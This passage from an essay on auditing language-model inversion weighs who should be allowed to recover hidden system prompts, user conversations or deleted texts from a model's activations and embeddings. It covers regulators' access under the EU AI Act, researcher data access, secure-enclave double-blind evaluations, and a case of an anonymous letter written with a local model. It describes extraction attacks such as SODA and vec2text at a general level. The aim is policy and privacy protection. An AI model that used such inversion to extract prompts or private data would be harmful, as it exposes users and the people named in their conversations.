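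These measures mainly protect the developer's property. They do less to protect users from a dishonest auditor who inverts activations from real conversations, the scenario Dong and colleagues describe. The team tested four defences, including rounding the activations and adding noise. None stopped an attacker who lacked the weights unless it also made the activations much less useful. Auditors should therefore have deep access to the model but work with invented prompts wherever they can.

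### Regulators and courts

A regulator doesn't need the company's voluntary cooperation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can evaluate a model directly if the developer's documents are insufficient, or if an official panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk.

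The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it for an evaluation. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. That would be enough to run any of the white-box inversion methods.

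The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. The developer can object to an expert but has no automatic veto.

The Commission can require a developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This stops the developer from seeing the test questions and preparing for them. But the developer may then have no record if an expert reads users' conversations without a good reason. An independent body could keep the log instead and open it only if someone complains.

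The regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and those objectives concern the model. It doesn't give the Commission a general right to investigate a shop that hides a product recall in its chatbot's system prompt. Consumer authorities would have to pursue such a case under other laws.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some independent researchers a narrower right. Under Article 40, they can apply through a national authority for non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. To become "vetted", researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They can use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. If a request would endanger the company's security or trade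 secrets, the company can ask for changes to it. This system is a useful precedent because an authority approves each project, but researchers could use it to study a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a service the law covers.

Courts can force both sides of a dispute to produce evidence and can restrict who reads it. But they usually act only after someone has sued, and the order to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations shows how many uninvolved people a court may expose. Regulators and courts have the best claim to compulsory access, provided they ask for a log entry before trying to reconstruct one.

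### People, operators and the public

Operators can use inversion to test their own systems without exposing anyone else. Before launch, a bank can run an inverter on its chatbot's answers, compare the results with the actual system prompt to see exactly what leaked, and move those details somewhere the model can't read. But an operator with something to hide won't use inversion to investigate itself.

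People whose records are in a database have the strongest personal interest but seldom have access to the data. A patient who wants to know whether a clinic still has an embedding of her file can't search for it herself, and giving her the whole database would expose every other patient. The clinic can run the search for her after checking her identity.

Publishing inversion tools openly gives them to everyone, including thieves, but it also lets outsiders check whether the tools work, as Seputis and colleagues did with vec2text. If only a few companies had the software, a clinic deciding whether to store embeddings would have to rely on those companies' claims.

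To limit misuse, Skapars and colleagues advise companies to avoid exposing model weights where possible. If developers stopped releasing weights, however, outsiders could no longer use SODA without the developer's permission.

Researchers can publish a method and its results but withhold an inverter trained on medical notes, sharing it only with people who want to test a defence. This would slow down a casual thief more than a determined one, but it would inconvenience honest researchers very little.

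### Getting an answer without seeing the data

A secure enclave, the kind of protected environment that Meta uses for Incognito Chat, could let an auditor test private material without reading it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations that don't trust each other can use one:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip.
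2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software that is running and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. Each organisation compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has agreed to, and sends its data only if they match.
5. The enclave runs the code that both sides approved, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key.

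If either side also wants to hide part of its code, software checks that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial that Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran in 2024. They tested GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset, as stand-ins for a secret model and secret test data. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took just over one minute, and preparing and approving the computation took the rest.

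In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that involved real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts on subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both trials.

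This is real progress, but AVERI still had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code could not be inspected and was not covered by the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system from its public source to confirm the fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. In theory, the protection fails only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together against a user, but here the cloud provider was Google, the company under test. A regulator should insist on another provider, or at least independent verification.

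*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a step after the audit. The enclave publishes the result with fingerprints of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model, another enclave attests that the answer came from the audited model. The user gets signed evidence linking the prompt, the answer and the audit result, which they can show to a regulator if something goes wrong. A service could offer this without keeping a central log.

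Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics card. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Newer graphics cards support enclaves directly, and Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5%, so speed is becoming a smaller obstacle than agreeing on the code and the contracts.

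None of these trials involved inversion, but the same arrangement could work for it. Suppose a company deleted its customers' complaints but kept the embeddings, and an auditor wants to know how many complaints mentioned a certain drug. An enclave could invert the embeddings, count the texts that name the drug and release only the total. The auditor couldn't read the recovered texts to catch mistakes, but the code could embed each text again and count only those whose embedding exactly matches the original. The total would then be too low, but it would include few incorrectly recovered complaints.

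An enclave can't verify that the company loaded the whole database. It also protects only what the agreed result leaves out, so if an auditor needs the exact wording of an operator's hidden instruction, the enclave has to release it. Even 20 yes-or-no answers can be enough to pick out one prompt from a million candidates. A flaw in the software inside an enclave can also expose everything the enclave processes, as the break-in at NEAR AI showed.

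### Rules for each inversion

Even without an enclave, auditors could also adopt rules like those in the 2024 trial. Anyone proposing a test had to submit policies stating which data the code would use, how it would run and who would receive the result. Both organisations had to approve the code, and a shared log recorded every action. Afterwards, the software removed any remaining data from the enclave.

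An auditor requesting an inversion should state the incident and the question to be answered, such as whether the system prompt mentioned a recall. The inversion code should then return only the passage about the recall, or a yes or no if that is enough. A regulator or judge should settle disagreements over the question, because a company under investigation could block the audit if it had a veto.

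Deletion has to cover the recovered text as well as the embeddings or activations it came from. Deleting this material can conflict with the need to let others check the result, so an auditor could give the evidence to a court or regulator under seal and delete every other copy. The sealed copy should have an expiry date that applies if the incident never leads to a case.

### An anonymous letter from a local model

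All these arrangements assume that some company has the evidence. Suppose parents at a school receive an anonymous letter warning that a teacher "shouldn't be alone with children". The writer produced it with an open-weight model on a laptop, so no provider has a log. The prompt may have included the teacher's epilepsy, which the letter doesn't mention.

| Who investigates | What they could learn | Who would be exposed |
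|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Possible prompts, but nothing more certain than an outsider with the same weights could find | The teacher and the writer, to a company that may have no connection with either |
| An accredited auditor | The same, or more if the school or police supply better evidence | The teacher and the writer, to someone with a duty of confidentiality |
| Police with a court's permission | The exact prompt, if the laptop has a saved conversation | The teacher, the writer and anyone else mentioned in the files they read |
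| The teacher | Whether mentioning epilepsy in a prompt makes the letter more likely | Nobody new, unless she shares the result |
| Any member of the public | Possible prompts | The teacher, to everyone who reads what they post |

Inversion would probably fail here. The investigator has only text, and the prompt is likely to be much longer than the ones SODA can recover. SODA's text-only version also assumes that the software always picked the most likely token, which Skapars and colleagues describe as uncommon in deployed systems. The investigator also might not know which model wrote the letter.

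A failed inversion could still hurt the teacher. Trained inverters fill gaps with plausible words, so one might return a prompt about a teacher with a drinking problem. If a stranger posted that as the "recovered prompt", readers couldn't tell that the drinking problem was made up. Nobody can stop strangers from running the tool on a public letter, but the law can punish them for spreading false or private claims about her health.

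The teacher could use the model more carefully than an investigator who has to guess, because she already knows she has epilepsy. She can calculate how likely the model is to produce the letter from prompts that mention it and from prompts that don't. A large difference would suggest that the writer knew about her epilepsy, though another detail in the prompt might explain the letter just as well. The result wouldn't identify the writer, and anyone verifying it would have to run the same prompts and would learn her diagnosis.

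If the police search the laptop, the warrant should limit them to conversations connected with the letter, since other files may contain more people's secrets. If they find no saved conversation but find a screenshot showing the letter's word probabilities, they should protect the screenshot as carefully as they would the prompt.
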